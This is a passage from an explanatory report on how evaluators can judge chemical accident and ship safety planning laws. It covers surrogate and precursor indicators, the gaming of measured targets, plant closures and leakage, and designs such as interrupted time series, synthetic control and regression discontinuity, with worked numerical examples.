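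Few studies have tested this against actual major accidents. Rosenthal and colleagues reviewed the attempts up to 2006, most of which used surveys of workers or audits of management systems. Surveys can predict ordinary injuries well. At 12 facilities of one company, survey scores had a correlation of −0.87 with average injury rates over three years. There was no comparable result for major accidents.

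One European study gave a safety questionnaire and an audit to six high-hazard chemical sites in four countries. It claimed strong support for the questionnaire but did not establish a robust correlation between either measure and the sites' recorded leaks and injuries. This is unsurprising, because a British site of this type reports a dangerous leak or similar event only about once in ten years. In the first year of another study, which covered 13 offshore oil and gas companies, installations where workers rated safety communication more highly had fewer workers reporting an accident. In the second year, none of the survey's scales was significantly related to accident reports.

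Rosenthal and colleagues also found little research on whether using near-miss systems reduces reportable chemical accidents. Researchers had instead used softer outcomes, such as accidents that workers reported in surveys, often at firms that had volunteered for the studies. Such firms may well be safer than average. Rosenthal and colleagues proposed a case-control study but did not carry it out.

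Norway has some of the best data on precursors. Its offshore safety regulator publishes yearly figures for several types, including leaks of oil or gas faster than 0.1 kg a second. Trond Kongsvik and colleagues (2011) compared leak figures with a survey of offshore workers and found that installations with a worse safety climate tended to have more leaks. A correlation with leaks is better evidence than a correlation with minor injuries, because a large gas leak needs only one more failure to become a fire.

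A leak is still a surrogate for a disaster. For many years the regulator reported that no leak of this size had ignited since 1992, so researchers can use the Norwegian data to link attitudes to leaks, but not leaks to disasters. To combine different types of event, the regulator weights each type by the number of deaths it might be expected to cause, based on engineering models and expert judgment.

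### When a surrogate is valid

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use blood pressure in place of heart attacks. The statistician Ross Prentice (1989) proposed that a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate also tests whether it affects the real outcome. Applied to a planning mandate, his conditions are usually stated as follows:

1. The law changes the surrogate.
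2. The law changes the harm.
3. The surrogate is related to the harm.
4. Once we know the surrogate, knowing whether the law applies tells us nothing more about the harm.

The fourth is the demanding one. Writing Z for the law, S for the surrogate and T for the harm:

*P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)*

Overdue repairs can serve as an example of a surrogate. Suppose plants with few overdue repairs have 4 accidents per 1,000 facility-years, plants with many have 12, and half of all plants are in each group. The average is 8. If a law raises the share of plants with few overdue repairs to 75%, and the fourth condition holds, the average falls to 6, a reduction of 25%.

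Now suppose that some plants clear the backlog by doing the repairs badly. The surrogate improves by the same amount as before, but covered plants with few overdue repairs now have 6 accidents per 1,000 facility-years instead of 4. The overall average is then 7.5, and the true reduction is only 6%.

To check the fourth condition, the evaluator would have to compare accidents at covered and uncovered plants with equally few overdue repairs. Distinguishing a rate of 4 from a rate of 6 takes about 20,000 facility-years in each group. Detecting the original fall from 8 to 6 directly would take about 27,000, so an evaluator with enough data to verify the surrogate would already have about three-quarters of the data needed to do without it.

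#### The surrogate paradox

A law can improve a surrogate that is related to harm and still make the harm worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The best-known case is a late-1980s trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who didn't.

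This could happen at a chemical plant if repairs require shutting down and restarting a unit, since restarting is dangerous, as it was at Texas City. Suppose each overdue repair adds 0.1 percentage points to the plant's yearly chance of an accident, and each restart adds 0.4 points. A law prompts the plant to clear four overdue repairs, which takes two extra restarts:

*−(4 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.4) = +0.4 percentage points*

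The paradox can also arise when the law improves the surrogate through changes that barely affect the risk of catastrophe. A manager who has to halve a list of 100 overdue repairs will probably start with the quick ones. The manager could meet the target by repainting 50 handrails and still leave a corroded pipe unrepaired.

#### The surrogate index

One surrogate rarely captures all of a law's effects. Susan Athey and three other economists (2019) proposed combining several into a surrogate index that predicts the long-term outcome. They tested it on a Californian job training program and found that six quarters of employment data would have been enough to estimate the program's effect over nine years.

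For plant safety, the evaluator would first take records from plants that have both indicators and accident counts, and use them to fit a prediction. For instance, the expected number of accidents per 1,000 facility-years might be:

*1 + (2 × yearly Tier 2 events) + (0.1 × overdue repairs)*

The evaluator then applies the formula to plants in the study. If covered plants average 1 Tier 2 event and 20 overdue repairs, their index is 5. If otherwise comparable uncovered plants average 1.5 events and 30 overdue repairs, their index is 7. The estimated effect is 2 fewer accidents per 1,000 facility-years.

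Together, the indicators still have to capture the law's whole effect on accidents. They must also have the same relationship to accidents in the study as in the data used to fit the formula. If the law leads plants to mark repairs as done without doing them, a count of 20 overdue repairs will no longer predict the same accident risk as before.

Fitting the formula also requires enough accidents. EPA's program had nearly 500 reportable accidents in 2016–2020, which might support a simple prediction. Only one of them killed several people, so no index fitted to those records could predict that kind of accident. Such an index could provide an earlier answer about ordinary accidents, but applying that answer to catastrophes would mean assuming that they follow the same pattern.

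### Precursor analysis at nuclear plants

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. In 1979 much the same combination of failures caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program to identify near misses like the one at Davis-Besse and work out how close each came to disaster.

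The NRC's analysts start with the event reports that plants must submit by law. For each event that looks serious enough, they use a model of the plant to work out which other protections would also have had to fail for the reactor core to be damaged, and how likely that was. The result is the conditional probability of core damage given the event. If inspectors find broken equipment that nobody has needed yet, the analysts calculate how much it raised the risk of core damage while it was broken. An event counts as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

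For precursors of different types i, the catastrophe rate is:

*Catastrophe rate = Σ (yearly number of type i × probability that type i becomes a catastrophe)*

Suppose a country's chemical plants have 40 precursors a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The expected rate of catastrophes is 40 × 1/2,000 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. After a planning law passes, there are 20 precursors a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected rate is 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02 a year, so the risk is the same even though the number of precursors has halved.

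This could easily happen, because the 1 in 2,000 might be an average of 20 harmless events and 20 that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating. A law that prevents only the harmless ones, perhaps because they are cheaper to prevent, leaves the whole risk in place. A count of near misses can also hide a real benefit. If plants still have 40 precursors but add a barrier that halves each one's chance of escalating, the catastrophe rate falls to 0.01 while the count stays the same.

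A few severe precursors can also outweigh all the others. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which equals the sum for 6,000 events at the program's lower limit. An evaluator should therefore compare the weighted sums and look closely at the precursors that add most to them.

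#### Where the probabilities come from

The weak point is the conditional probability, which analysts have to model because there are too few catastrophes to measure it. Suppose a tank is overfilling and three safeguards could still prevent a spill: an alarm that fails 1 time in 10, an operator who fails to act 1 time in 10, and an automatic valve that fails 1 time in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance of a spill is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000. But if a power cut disables all three safeguards 1 time in 100, the chance is about 1 in 95, which is about 21 times as high.

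Shared causes like this are common in real accidents. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board investigated failures in the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and high-level alarm, and in a separate alarm on the vent system. Modeling these failures as independent would have made the disaster look almost impossible.

Different analysts can therefore reach very different results from the same events. An early NRC study of precursors from 1969 to 1979 put the rate of severe core damage at between one per 220 and one per 590 reactor-years, and the nuclear industry argued in a review that this was far too high. An error that multiplies every probability by the same factor doesn't bias a percentage change, just as a constant undercount doesn't. To keep the error constant, the evaluator should have the same analysts score every event with the same model, without telling them which plants the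 law covers. The analysts should also score each event with the barriers the plant had at the time, or the estimate will miss the effect of any barriers that the law led plants to add.

Chemical plants would be harder to analyse in this way. The NRC regulates about a hundred reactors of a few basic designs and has a detailed model of each, whereas the chemical accident rules cover thousands of facilities that have little in common.

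### When an indicator becomes a target

The National Academies committee on high-hazard industries thought that regulators could use precursors to monitor the effects of their rules, and that companies could use them to assess their own programs. But it cautioned that precursors might correlate too weakly with major accidents to justify an enforceable limit, such as a maximum number of near misses per plant.

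An indicator doesn't need to be as reliable for evaluation as for enforcement. A regulator who fines a plant for having six near misses needs to be confident that the plant is dangerous. An evaluator compares averages over hundreds of plants, so random errors in individual plants' figures largely cancel out. But a systematic error, such as the badly done repairs in the earlier example, affects the average as much as it affects a single plant.

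Enforcement can create such errors. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Hopkins similarly said that companies usually attend to what they measure and neglect the rest. According to CCPS, a good indicator is, among other things, independent of pressure to achieve a particular result. An indicator that determines bonuses or fines lacks that independence, even if it predicted accidents well before it was used that way.

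Some RP 754 definitions leave room for judgment. The cost of a fire includes repairs and clean-up but excludes lost business and fines, and plants often have to estimate how much gas escaped. A manager under pressure could settle on a figure just below the Tier 1 threshold. The evaluator can look for this by counting releases just above and just below the threshold. If plants report 12 releases of 400 to 500 kg of flammable gas and only 3 of 500 to 600 kg, the split is suspicious. If the two ranges were equally likely, 12 or more of the 15 releases would fall in the lower one less than 2% of the time. Smaller releases are normally a little more common, so the evaluator should compare the split with the one from before the law.

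Leading indicators are even easier to improve on paper, because plants control them directly. It helps to keep at least one measure with no reward or penalty attached. For example, outside engineers could test a random sample of relief valves at covered and uncovered plants before and after the law. If covered plants report that on-time valve testing has risen from 70% to 95%, but the engineers find that valves stick as often as before, the extra testing has probably not made the plants safer.

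## Accounting for closures, relocation and substitution

A state's accidents or pollution can fall after a planning mandate even if no plant has become safer. Dangerous plants may close, production may move to another state, or firms may switch to a chemical that nobody tracks. Closing a plant costs far more than fixing a valve, and moving a hazard may not help anyone, so an evaluator has to separate these changes from improvements in plant safety.

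### Splitting up a change in the total

A plant's releases equal its output multiplied by its releases per unit of output. The change in an industry's total therefore has four parts:

*Change in total = change in rates at surviving plants + shifts of output between surviving plants + releases from new plants − releases from closed plants*

In this invented example, output is in thousands of tons, the rate is in pounds per ton, and releases are in thousands of pounds.

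| Plant | Before: output × rate = releases | After: output × rate = releases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 × 1 = 100 | 140 × 1 = 140 |
| B | 100 × 3 = 300 | 60 × 2.5 = 150 |
| C | 50 × 6 = 300 | Closed |
| D | Not yet built | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| Total releases | 700 | 340 |

Total output stayed at 250, and releases fell by 360. Only plant B became cleaner. Its release rate fell by 0.5 and its output averaged 80, so cleaner production accounts for 40 of the 360. Moving 40 thousand tons of output from B to A cut releases by another 70, using each plant's average rate (2.75 × 40 − 1 × 40). C's closure removed 300, and D's opening added 50.

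*Environmental Regulations and the Clean-Up of Manufacturing* (Najjar and Cherniwchan, 2017) estimated similar shares for Canadian air quality rules, which were stricter for certain industries in cities where the air exceeded a national limit for fine particles or ozone. The paper compared plants across cities, industries and years, then calculated the share of the fall in manufacturing pollution per dollar of output from 2004 to 2010 that the rules explained.

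| Part of the fall explained by | Fine particles | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner production | 3% | 41% |
| Shifts of output between plants | 11% | 14% |
| Closures | 7% | 9% |
| All three, less a small overlap | 21% | 61% |

They attribute the difference to equipment costs. A filter for fine particles is a large fixed expense, while a burner that produces less nitrogen oxide is fairly cheap. Among plants that emitted fine particles, the least productive third cut output by about 20% and did not become significantly cleaner.

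The shares are uncertain. The 3% relies on an estimated 4% fall in particle emissions per dollar of sales, with a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, so plants may have become much cleaner or no cleaner. The estimated effects on output and closures at plants emitting nitrogen oxides were not statistically significant either. But the general point probably applies to planning mandates too, because much of the cost of writing a plan is the same for small and large plants, which could push production towards larger ones.

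### How chlorine manufacturing became cleaner

Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, studied American chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001. Most plants make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water in cells. Older types of cell contain mercury or asbestos, and newer membrane cells do the least environmental damage. Membrane cells' share of the industry's capacity grew from under 1% in 1975 to 20% in 2001.

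Snyder and colleagues used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a plant converts to membrane cells in a given year if it has not already done so. They built a second model for the chance of closing. In their samples, 8 of 51 plants converted and 21 of 55 closed.

No environmental rule had a statistically significant effect on whether chlorine plants converted to the cleaner technology, but rules on industries that buy chlorine did affect closures. Without these rules, an average plant had a 2.1% chance of closing each year. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals made with chlorine, raised that chance by 15.4 percentage points for the plants it affected, and a 1998 rule on paper mills raised it by 11.2 points. Snyder and colleagues concluded that regulation had spread the cleaner technology by closing older plants rather than converting them.

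The evidence on closures is suggestive but not robust, because the effects of both rules lost statistical significance when the model allowed the underlying risk of closure to change over time. The evidence on conversion is weaker because there were only eight conversions. In one version of the model, reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) roughly doubled the chance of conversion, but the 95% interval ran from a 75% reduction to a nineteenfold increase.

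The study also shows how closures can create a false effect. Plants that reported to the TRI seemed about 80% less likely to close than plants that did not. Snyder and colleagues suspect this estimate only reflects a difference between earlier and later years, because nearly every plant still open in 1986 had to report.

They did not model the opening of new plants, because nobody can list the firms that considered building one and decided against it. If a planning mandate deters a dangerous plant from opening, an evaluator who follows existing plants will miss that benefit.

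### When to count a closure as an effect of the law

A closure is an effect of the law only if the plant would otherwise have stayed open. If 12 of 100 covered plants close, compared with 8 of 100 similar uncovered plants, the law probably caused about four closures. The evaluator usually can't tell which four, and they may have been dirtier or smaller than the other eight, so multiplying four by the average plant's releases could misstate the effect of the closures on releases. It is better to compare total releases from all the plants that existed before the law, counting closed plants as zero, and then add the releases from new plants.

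The four closures count if a legislator wants to know whether the law reduced harm in the state, but the evaluator should report them separately if the question is whether planning makes a plant safer. Where another plant took over a closed plant's production, only the net change in harm counts.

Closures can also lower the accident rate without making any of the remaining plants safer. Suppose 90 plants average 1 accident per 100 facility-years and 10 dangerous ones average 10, which gives an overall rate of 1.9. If the dangerous plants close, the rate falls to 1, a drop of 47%. This composition effect appears in the data whether the law or a recession caused the closures.

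### Panels of surviving plants

Researchers often restrict their data to plants that report every year, which makes it easier to compare each plant with its own past. Bui and Kapon's panel, for example, contains only about a third of the plant-years in the TRI for 1988–2003, and their 11% reduction applies only to plants that stayed open and kept reporting throughout. It doesn't measure the change in a state's total pollution, which is what lawmakers usually want to know.

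The effect on total releases and the effect at surviving plants can differ widely. Suppose a state has 50 clean plants that each release 20,000 pounds and 50 dirty plants that each release 100,000. A law closes 20 of the dirty plants and changes nothing at the rest. Total releases fall by a third, from 6 million pounds to 4 million, but a panel of only the plants that stayed open shows no effect.

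A survivor panel can also show an effect where there is none. Suppose that, with or without the law, annual releases are rising by 10 thousand pounds a year at plants with worn-out equipment and falling by 10 thousand at an equal number of modern plants. If the cost of complying closes the worn-out plants in the covered state, average releases among the survivors will fall by 10 thousand pounds a year, while the average in the comparison state stays the same. The law will seem to have made the surviving plants cleaner, even though they would have improved by the same amount without it. Bui and Kapon found that patterns of plant opening and closing differed greatly between groups of states, and they acknowledge that this could affect which plants survive in their panel.

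The problem is worse for accidents because an accident can close a plant. The Philadelphia refinery exploded in 2019 and then left EPA's register, so a panel limited to plants that reported every year would omit both the refinery and its explosion.

Keeping closed plants in the data as zeros avoids this, but the evaluator should first check that they really closed. A plant can also disappear from a register because it changed owners or fell below a reporting threshold.

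### Production that moves to the comparison group

Leakage can cause an error in difference-in-differences that is larger than the amount of pollution that moves. If a firm responds to a law by moving production that releases 100 units of pollution from the covered state to the comparison state, and the production still releases 100 units there, the method estimates a 200-unit reduction even though total pollution hasn't changed.

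| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered state | 500 | 400 | −100 |
| Comparison state | 500 | 600 | +100 |
| Both states | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Difference-in-differences gives −100 − 100 = −200, but total pollution has not changed. The estimate counts the same 100 units twice, once when they leave and again when they arrive. (When information about cleaner methods spreads to the comparison state, the error goes the other way and the law's effect looks too small.)

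Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* shows that moving production can even increase total pollution when the regulated producers are cleaner than the unregulated ones. If the production in the table released 150 units at its new site, total pollution would rise by 50, but the estimated reduction would grow to 250.

#### How much leakage researchers have found

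Under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, regulators impose stricter rules in counties where a monitor records pollution above a national limit. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) found that when regulators tightened the rules for one plant, air emissions rose by 11% at the same firm's unregulated plants.

An earlier draft, Gibson's *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (2016), put the increase at 13% and worked out what it meant in pounds. It used TRI data from 1992 to 2014 on chemicals that count as particulates, and treated a plant as regulated if it was within about a kilometre of a monitor over the limit. The average regulated firm had 1.4 such plants, which cut their emissions by 38% from 8,970 pounds each:

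*1.4 × 0.38 × 8,970 = 4,772 pounds*

The firm also had 21 unregulated plants in the same broad industry, with average emissions of 717 pounds. Each regulated plant raised their emissions by 13%:

*21 × 0.13 × 1.4 × 717 = 2,740 pounds*

Leakage therefore cancelled out 57% of the reduction. With the published figure of 11% and the other numbers unchanged, it would be about 49%.

A placebo test supports the result. A plant's emissions did not rise when its firm's other plants were in a regulated county but more than eight kilometres from a monitor with readings over the limit, where they probably faced no stricter rules. Grouping plants by narrower industries gave a similar estimate, but it was no longer statistically significant.

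Leakage cancelled roughly half of the reduction at regulated plants, but it hardly affected Gibson's estimate of that reduction, because the plants that received the extra emissions were a small part of a large comparison group. An evaluator could therefore estimate the effect on regulated plants correctly and still report about twice the law's true total benefit.

*Intrafirm Leakage* (2020) found even more leakage. It reports that firms partly covered by the Clean Air Act's ozone rules increased emissions at unregulated plants and moved other plants out of regulated areas, and that these responses together fully offset the reductions at regulated plants. The effects were strongest in highly productive firms and in industries whose goods are easily traded.

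Leakage can occur without any factory moving. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State-Federal Regulations* examined state limits on greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers also had to meet a national average for fuel economy, so selling more efficient cars in some states let them sell less efficient ones elsewhere. In a simulation, this offset 70 to 80% of the reductions from new cars in the states with limits.

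Rules that restrict emissions directly usually cost more to comply with than a duty to write a plan, so a planning mandate probably causes less leakage. An evaluator should still check for it.

#### Keeping leakage out of the comparison

The evaluator can start by linking plants that have the same owner. The TRI identifies each plant's parent company, but Gibson warns that the evaluator will underestimate leakage if the register lists a subsidiary instead of the ultimate owner. The evaluator can then remove uncovered plants belonging to covered firms, and other likely destinations for relocated activity, from the comparison group and estimate the change at those plants separately.

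Suppose a third state received none of the relocated production and had 500 units of pollution both before and after the law. Compared with that state, pollution fell by 100 units in the covered state and rose by 100 in the destination state, so the net effect across the two is zero. An analysis that ignored the destination state's increase would estimate a reduction of 100, which is correct for the covered state but wrong for the two states together.

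Comparing plants works only if the law leaves some of them unaffected. If many firms sell the same product nationwide, any of their plants could take over production from the covered state. To look for such shifts, Gibson checked whether emissions at unregulated plants rose with the number of regulated plants in the same state, and found no increase. The test would not detect production that moved to another state.

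### From air to water, and from one chemical to another

A plant can also shift its pollution, for example from air to water, without relocating production. Wet scrubbers clean exhaust gas by spraying it with water, and the plant must then dispose of the polluted water. Gibson found that plants regulated under the Clean Air Act increased their releases to water by 105%.

That percentage sounds worse than it is, because most plants release much less to water than to air. In the 2016 draft's data, air emissions were about six times as large. Suppose a plant releases 600 pounds to air and 100 to water. Cutting air releases by 38% and raising water releases by 105% leaves 372 and 205 pounds, so total releases fall by 18%. The water result is also fairly fragile, since it lost statistical significance when Gibson changed the distance that defined a regulated plant.

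Some earlier studies of the Clean Air Act found no such shift. Gibson argues that they treated every plant in a county as regulated, even though regulators had concentrated on the few plants near monitors with readings above the limit.

Pollution prevention is supposed to avoid substitution by producing less waste. Lee and Bi, in *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution?* (*PLOS ONE*, 2019), tested this with TRI data from 1991 to 2011. Plants that adopted more prevention techniques did not change their ratio of water releases to air releases, but the amounts of waste they treated or recycled rose relative to the amounts they released.

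Lee and Bi see this as a possible sign that plants rely more on treatment and recycling, but the ratio can also rise because plants release less. A plant that releases 100 pounds and treats 100 will double its ratio if it either cuts releases to 50 or treats 200, so the evaluator needs the amounts as well as the ratio. The plants in the study adopted the techniques voluntarily, and plants required by law to plan may behave differently.

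When a plant changes chemicals, even total pounds can be misleading. Suppose it replaces releases of 1,000 pounds of one solvent with 100 pounds of another that is 20 times as toxic per pound. Releases fall by 90%, but their total toxicity doubles. Weighting each chemical by its toxicity corrects for this, though the weights are rough. Gibson notes that different methods can produce weights for the same chemical that differ a thousandfold, and that some TRI chemicals have no weight at all. The evaluator should therefore try several sets of weights and report the unweighted total too. Weighting can't account for a replacement that is not on the register, so the evaluator also needs purchase records or the plans to see what plants switched to.

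### Plants that leave the rules by storing less

Chemical accident rules apply to plants that hold more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical, so a plant can leave the program by reducing its stock. Such a reduction may be one of the best things a planning mandate can achieve, since a smaller tank can't release as much. But if the plant still uses the same amount of the chemical, it will need more deliveries.

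Suppose a plant uses 120,000 pounds a year and the threshold is 10,000. It used to receive 10,000 pounds each month and hold up to 20,000. It now receives 5,000 pounds twice a month and never holds more than 9,000. The worst possible release from its tank has fallen by more than half. If the chance of a spill per trip stays the same, there will be twice as many spills on the road, each half as large. Whether people are safer depends on how likely a spill is in each place and on who lives near the plant and along the route.

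Closing a chemical plant can have a similar effect. According to Stavins and Miller, chlorine makers tend to locate near their customers because chlorine is hazardous to transport. If a law closes a chlorine plant but its customers stay open, they may have to bring chlorine in by rail.

Recorded accidents also fall when plants leave the program, because those plants no longer have to report. EPA's program had 886 fewer facilities in 2023 than in 2014, and 66 fewer accidents a year. If those 886 had kept having accidents at the 2014 average rate, about 10 or 11 accidents a year would be missing from the register, or roughly a sixth of the decline. The share could be higher if more than 886 plants left and new ones replaced some of them, or if the plants that left were unusually dangerous.

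To find out where the risk moved, an evaluator can look for plants that cut their stocks to just below the threshold after the law passed. Local emergency planners may have records of these smaller stocks, which the accident program doesn't cover. Adding transport spills of the same chemicals to the plants' accidents would show whether the total had fallen, as long as the evaluator counts spills along the whole route and not just in the covered state.

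## Evaluating a law that covers everyone or arrives with other rules

Difference-in-differences requires a comparison group of firms that the law doesn't cover, and some laws cover every firm. The two federal chemical accident rules apply across the United States, and they took effect within a few years of each other and of several related changes. An evaluator therefore has to separate the law's effect from everything else that happened over the same period, usually without an outside comparison group.

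### Two accident rules and what surrounded them

Congress ordered both rules in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, a year after an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. OSHA's rule, the Process Safety Management standard, protects workers, and EPA's rule, the Risk Management Program, also protects people living nearby.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1986 | A right-to-know law requires plants to report the hazardous chemicals they hold and release |
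| 1988 | The chemical industry launches Responsible Care |
| 1992 | OSHA publishes its rule |
| 1994–97 | Plants complete their first OSHA hazard analyses in stages |
| 1996 | EPA publishes its rule |
| 1998 | The Chemical Safety Board starts investigating accidents |
| 1999 | The first EPA plans are due, and Congress restricts public access to their worst-case scenarios |

The two rules overlap by design, because the Act required EPA to coordinate with OSHA. EPA describes the prevention duties in Program 3, its strictest tier, as "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's. For a plant already under OSHA's rule, EPA's rule mainly added a worst-case analysis, emergency planning and a plan filed with the government. If accidents at such plants fell by 40% during the 1990s, the fall could have come from either rule, bad publicity, Responsible Care or better equipment.

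The accident records start too late to help much. EPA's own rule created its accident register, and the first plans covered the previous five years, so the register goes back only to about 1994, two years after OSHA's rule. EPA had an older database of releases, but it used the 1987–93 figures to choose which industries to put in Program 3. Some of those industries had probably had a few unusually bad years and would have improved without the rule.

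Accidents can also fall when the rules stay the same. EPA's count of reportable accidents dropped by 45% between 2014 and 2023, although plants had much the same prevention duties at the end of that period as at the start. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that EPA added prevention duties in 2017 but repealed most of them in 2019, before plants had to comply. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made a law that began in the middle of the period look effective.

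### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series allows for an existing trend. The evaluator fits a line to the years before the law and tests whether the outcome jumped or changed direction afterwards:

*Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ*

Y is the number of accidents in year t, T is the year the law began, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The existing trend is β₁, the immediate change in level is β₂, and the change in slope is β₃. The error term e covers chance variation. The law's estimated effect k years after it began is β₂ + β₃k.

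Suppose accidents are falling by 5 a year and are on course to reach 100 in the year the law begins. Instead there are 90 that year, and the number then falls by 8 a year. The change in level is −10 and the change in slope is −3. After four years there are 58 accidents, compared with 80 on the old trend, so the estimated effect is −10 − (3 × 4) = −22.

Because planning mandates usually work gradually, they are more likely to change the slope than the level. A gradual change is harder to attribute to a law because many other things also change gradually.

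A law's estimated effect depends heavily on the baseline trend. EPA's accident counts for 2016–2020 were 127, 109, 92, 100 and 60. If a hypothetical law had begun in 2019, a comparison of averages would show a 27% fall, from 109 accidents a year before the law to 80 a year afterwards. But if we extend the 2016–18 trend, we would expect 131 accidents in 2019 and 2020 combined, and there were 160, or 22% more. Three years are too few to establish a trend, but evaluators of a new law often have little more data than that.

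Several things besides a law can bend a trend:

- **Production.** Plants that run less have fewer chances to have an accident. The pandemic may explain part of the drop in 2020.
- **Reporting.** EPA warned that late reports could leave its counts for the most recent years too low.
- **The number of plants.** The evaluator can allow for this by modelling accidents per facility.
- **The disaster that prompted the law.** Accidents tend to fall after a disaster even without a new law, as explained earlier.

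Accident counts in neighbouring years also tend to resemble each other, so ordinary standard errors are often too small.

An evaluator can also track a series that the law should not affect. If spills of the same chemicals from trucks and trains started falling in the same year as accidents at plants, the cause was probably something other than a rule for plants. The evaluator can subtract the change in those spills from the change in plant accidents, as in difference-in-differences.

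### Synthetic control

A foreign chemical industry could serve as the comparison, but no single country is likely to match the United States. The synthetic control method, which the economist Alberto Abadie and his colleagues developed, builds a match from several "donors". It gives each donor j a weight w between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average tracks the covered industry as closely as possible before the law. The effect in each later year is:

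*Effect = covered industry's outcome − Σ (wⱼ × donor j's outcome)*

Suppose American plants had 10 accidents per 1,000 plants two years before the law and 8 the year before. Country A had 12 and 9, and country B had 6 in both years. Giving A a weight of two-thirds and B one-third reproduces the American figures. If A and B both have 6 after the law and the United States has 5, the estimated effect is −1 accident per 1,000 plants.

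Foreign industries are weak donors for these rules because they were subject to similar laws. The European Union had regulated major chemical hazards since 1982 under the Seveso Directive. In 1996, the year of EPA's rule, it revised the directive to require safety management systems at the most hazardous plants. The revision applied from February 1999, four months before the first EPA plans were due. A comparison with Europe would therefore estimate the difference between the two laws' effects, and that difference might be close to zero even if both laws prevented many accidents.

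European governments also define a reportable accident differently, and multinational companies often use the same safety standards everywhere. The usual test treats each donor country as if it had passed the law, so with only 12 donors the p-value cannot be below 1 in 13, or about 8%.

### Thresholds

A national law usually applies only above a size threshold. OSHA's rule covers processes with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and EPA's covers those with more than 2,500. A regression discontinuity design compares plants just above a threshold with plants just below it, on the assumption that nothing else changes abruptly there. The comparison at 1,500 pounds would isolate the effect of OSHA's rule, and the one at 2,500 would isolate what EPA's rule adds for plants already subject to OSHA's.

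Few data sets allow such neat comparisons. EPA's register covers only plants above EPA's limit, so the evaluator would need other records, such as the spill reports that all facilities must make to the National Response Center. There may also be few plants close to the limit, because chlorine often comes in 2,000-pound containers. A plant with one container is below the limit and a plant with two is well above it.

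The number of plants near the limit also determines the study's power. If 5% of EPA's 11,500 facilities were just above a limit and as many plants were just below it, the evaluator would need about 12 years of data to detect a halving of the average accident rate. Even then, the result would apply to plants near the limit and much less to refineries, which hold far more than the limit and are more likely to have a catastrophe.

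Managers can also choose which side of the limit their plants fall on. If 50 plants would normally fall in each 100-pound band, but the evaluator finds 80 in the band just below the limit and 20 in the band just above it, about 30 plants have probably cut their stock to avoid the law. Economists call this bunching. Those 30 may be the plants whose managers most dislike safety rules, in which case the plants just below the limit are no longer a fair comparison. The evaluator can leave out the two bands next to the limit, but the remaining plants on either side are less alike.

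### Early compliers and uneven inspection

A universal law requires less change from firms that were already doing what it requires. Suppose accidents per 1,000 plants fall from 12 to 8 at plants that had a safety program before the law and from 20 to 10 at plants that did not. The rate fell by 6 more in the second group. The law could have caused that difference, but plants with bad records also have cheaper improvements left to make, and some of their bad record was bad luck. The evaluator needs data from several years before the law to see whether these plants were already catching up.

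Inspections can also vary under a uniform law. In 2009 OSHA began a pilot program of chemical plant inspections in three of its ten regions, and in 2011 it extended the program nationwide. Comparing the regions between 2009 and 2011 would show the effect of more inspections but not the effect of the rule, because plants in all ten regions had the same duties. If inspections made no difference, plants may have been complying already, or the duties may not prevent accidents.

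Staged deadlines are useful only if the order has little to do with risk. OSHA required plants to finish a quarter of their first hazard analyses by May 1994 and all of them by May 1997, but told them to start with the most important. The processes that plants analysed early therefore differed from those they left until last.

### The ship safety code's two phases

The International Safety Management Code is a planning mandate that requires shipping companies to assess their risks, write procedures for operating ships safely and have their safety management systems audited. It became compulsory in July 1998 for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers, among others, and in July 2002 for most other cargo ships of at least 500 gross tons.

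For four years, container ships and general cargo ships could serve as the comparison group. Suppose losses fell from 40 to 28 per 10,000 ship-years among ships subject to the law and from 50 to 44 in the comparison group. The estimated effect is −12 − (−6) = −6 losses per 10,000 ship-years.

Comparing ships the law covered first with ships it covered later estimates the short-term effect on the first group, but only if both groups would otherwise have improved equally. That is doubtful because governments were imposing other rules on the first group. New structural standards for bulk carriers took effect in July 1999, and tankers were gradually changing to double hulls.

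The comparison may also understate the effect. Governments adopted the Code in 1993, so owners of container ships had years to prepare. Much of the work takes place in the company's office, so a company that needed a safety system for its tankers in 1998 may have used it for its container ships too.

The long-term effect is harder to identify. After July 2002 no large group of merchant ships was still due to come under the Code, and the effect on the first group may still have been growing. Comparing ships just above and below the size limit helps little, because many other international safety rules also start at 500 gross tons and shipbuilders deliberately build ships of 499.

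The European Union made the Code compulsory for car ferries early, in July 1996. Any effect of the earlier date is hard to separate from the effects of other responses to the sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, which killed 852 people in 1994.

### Dividing credit among rules

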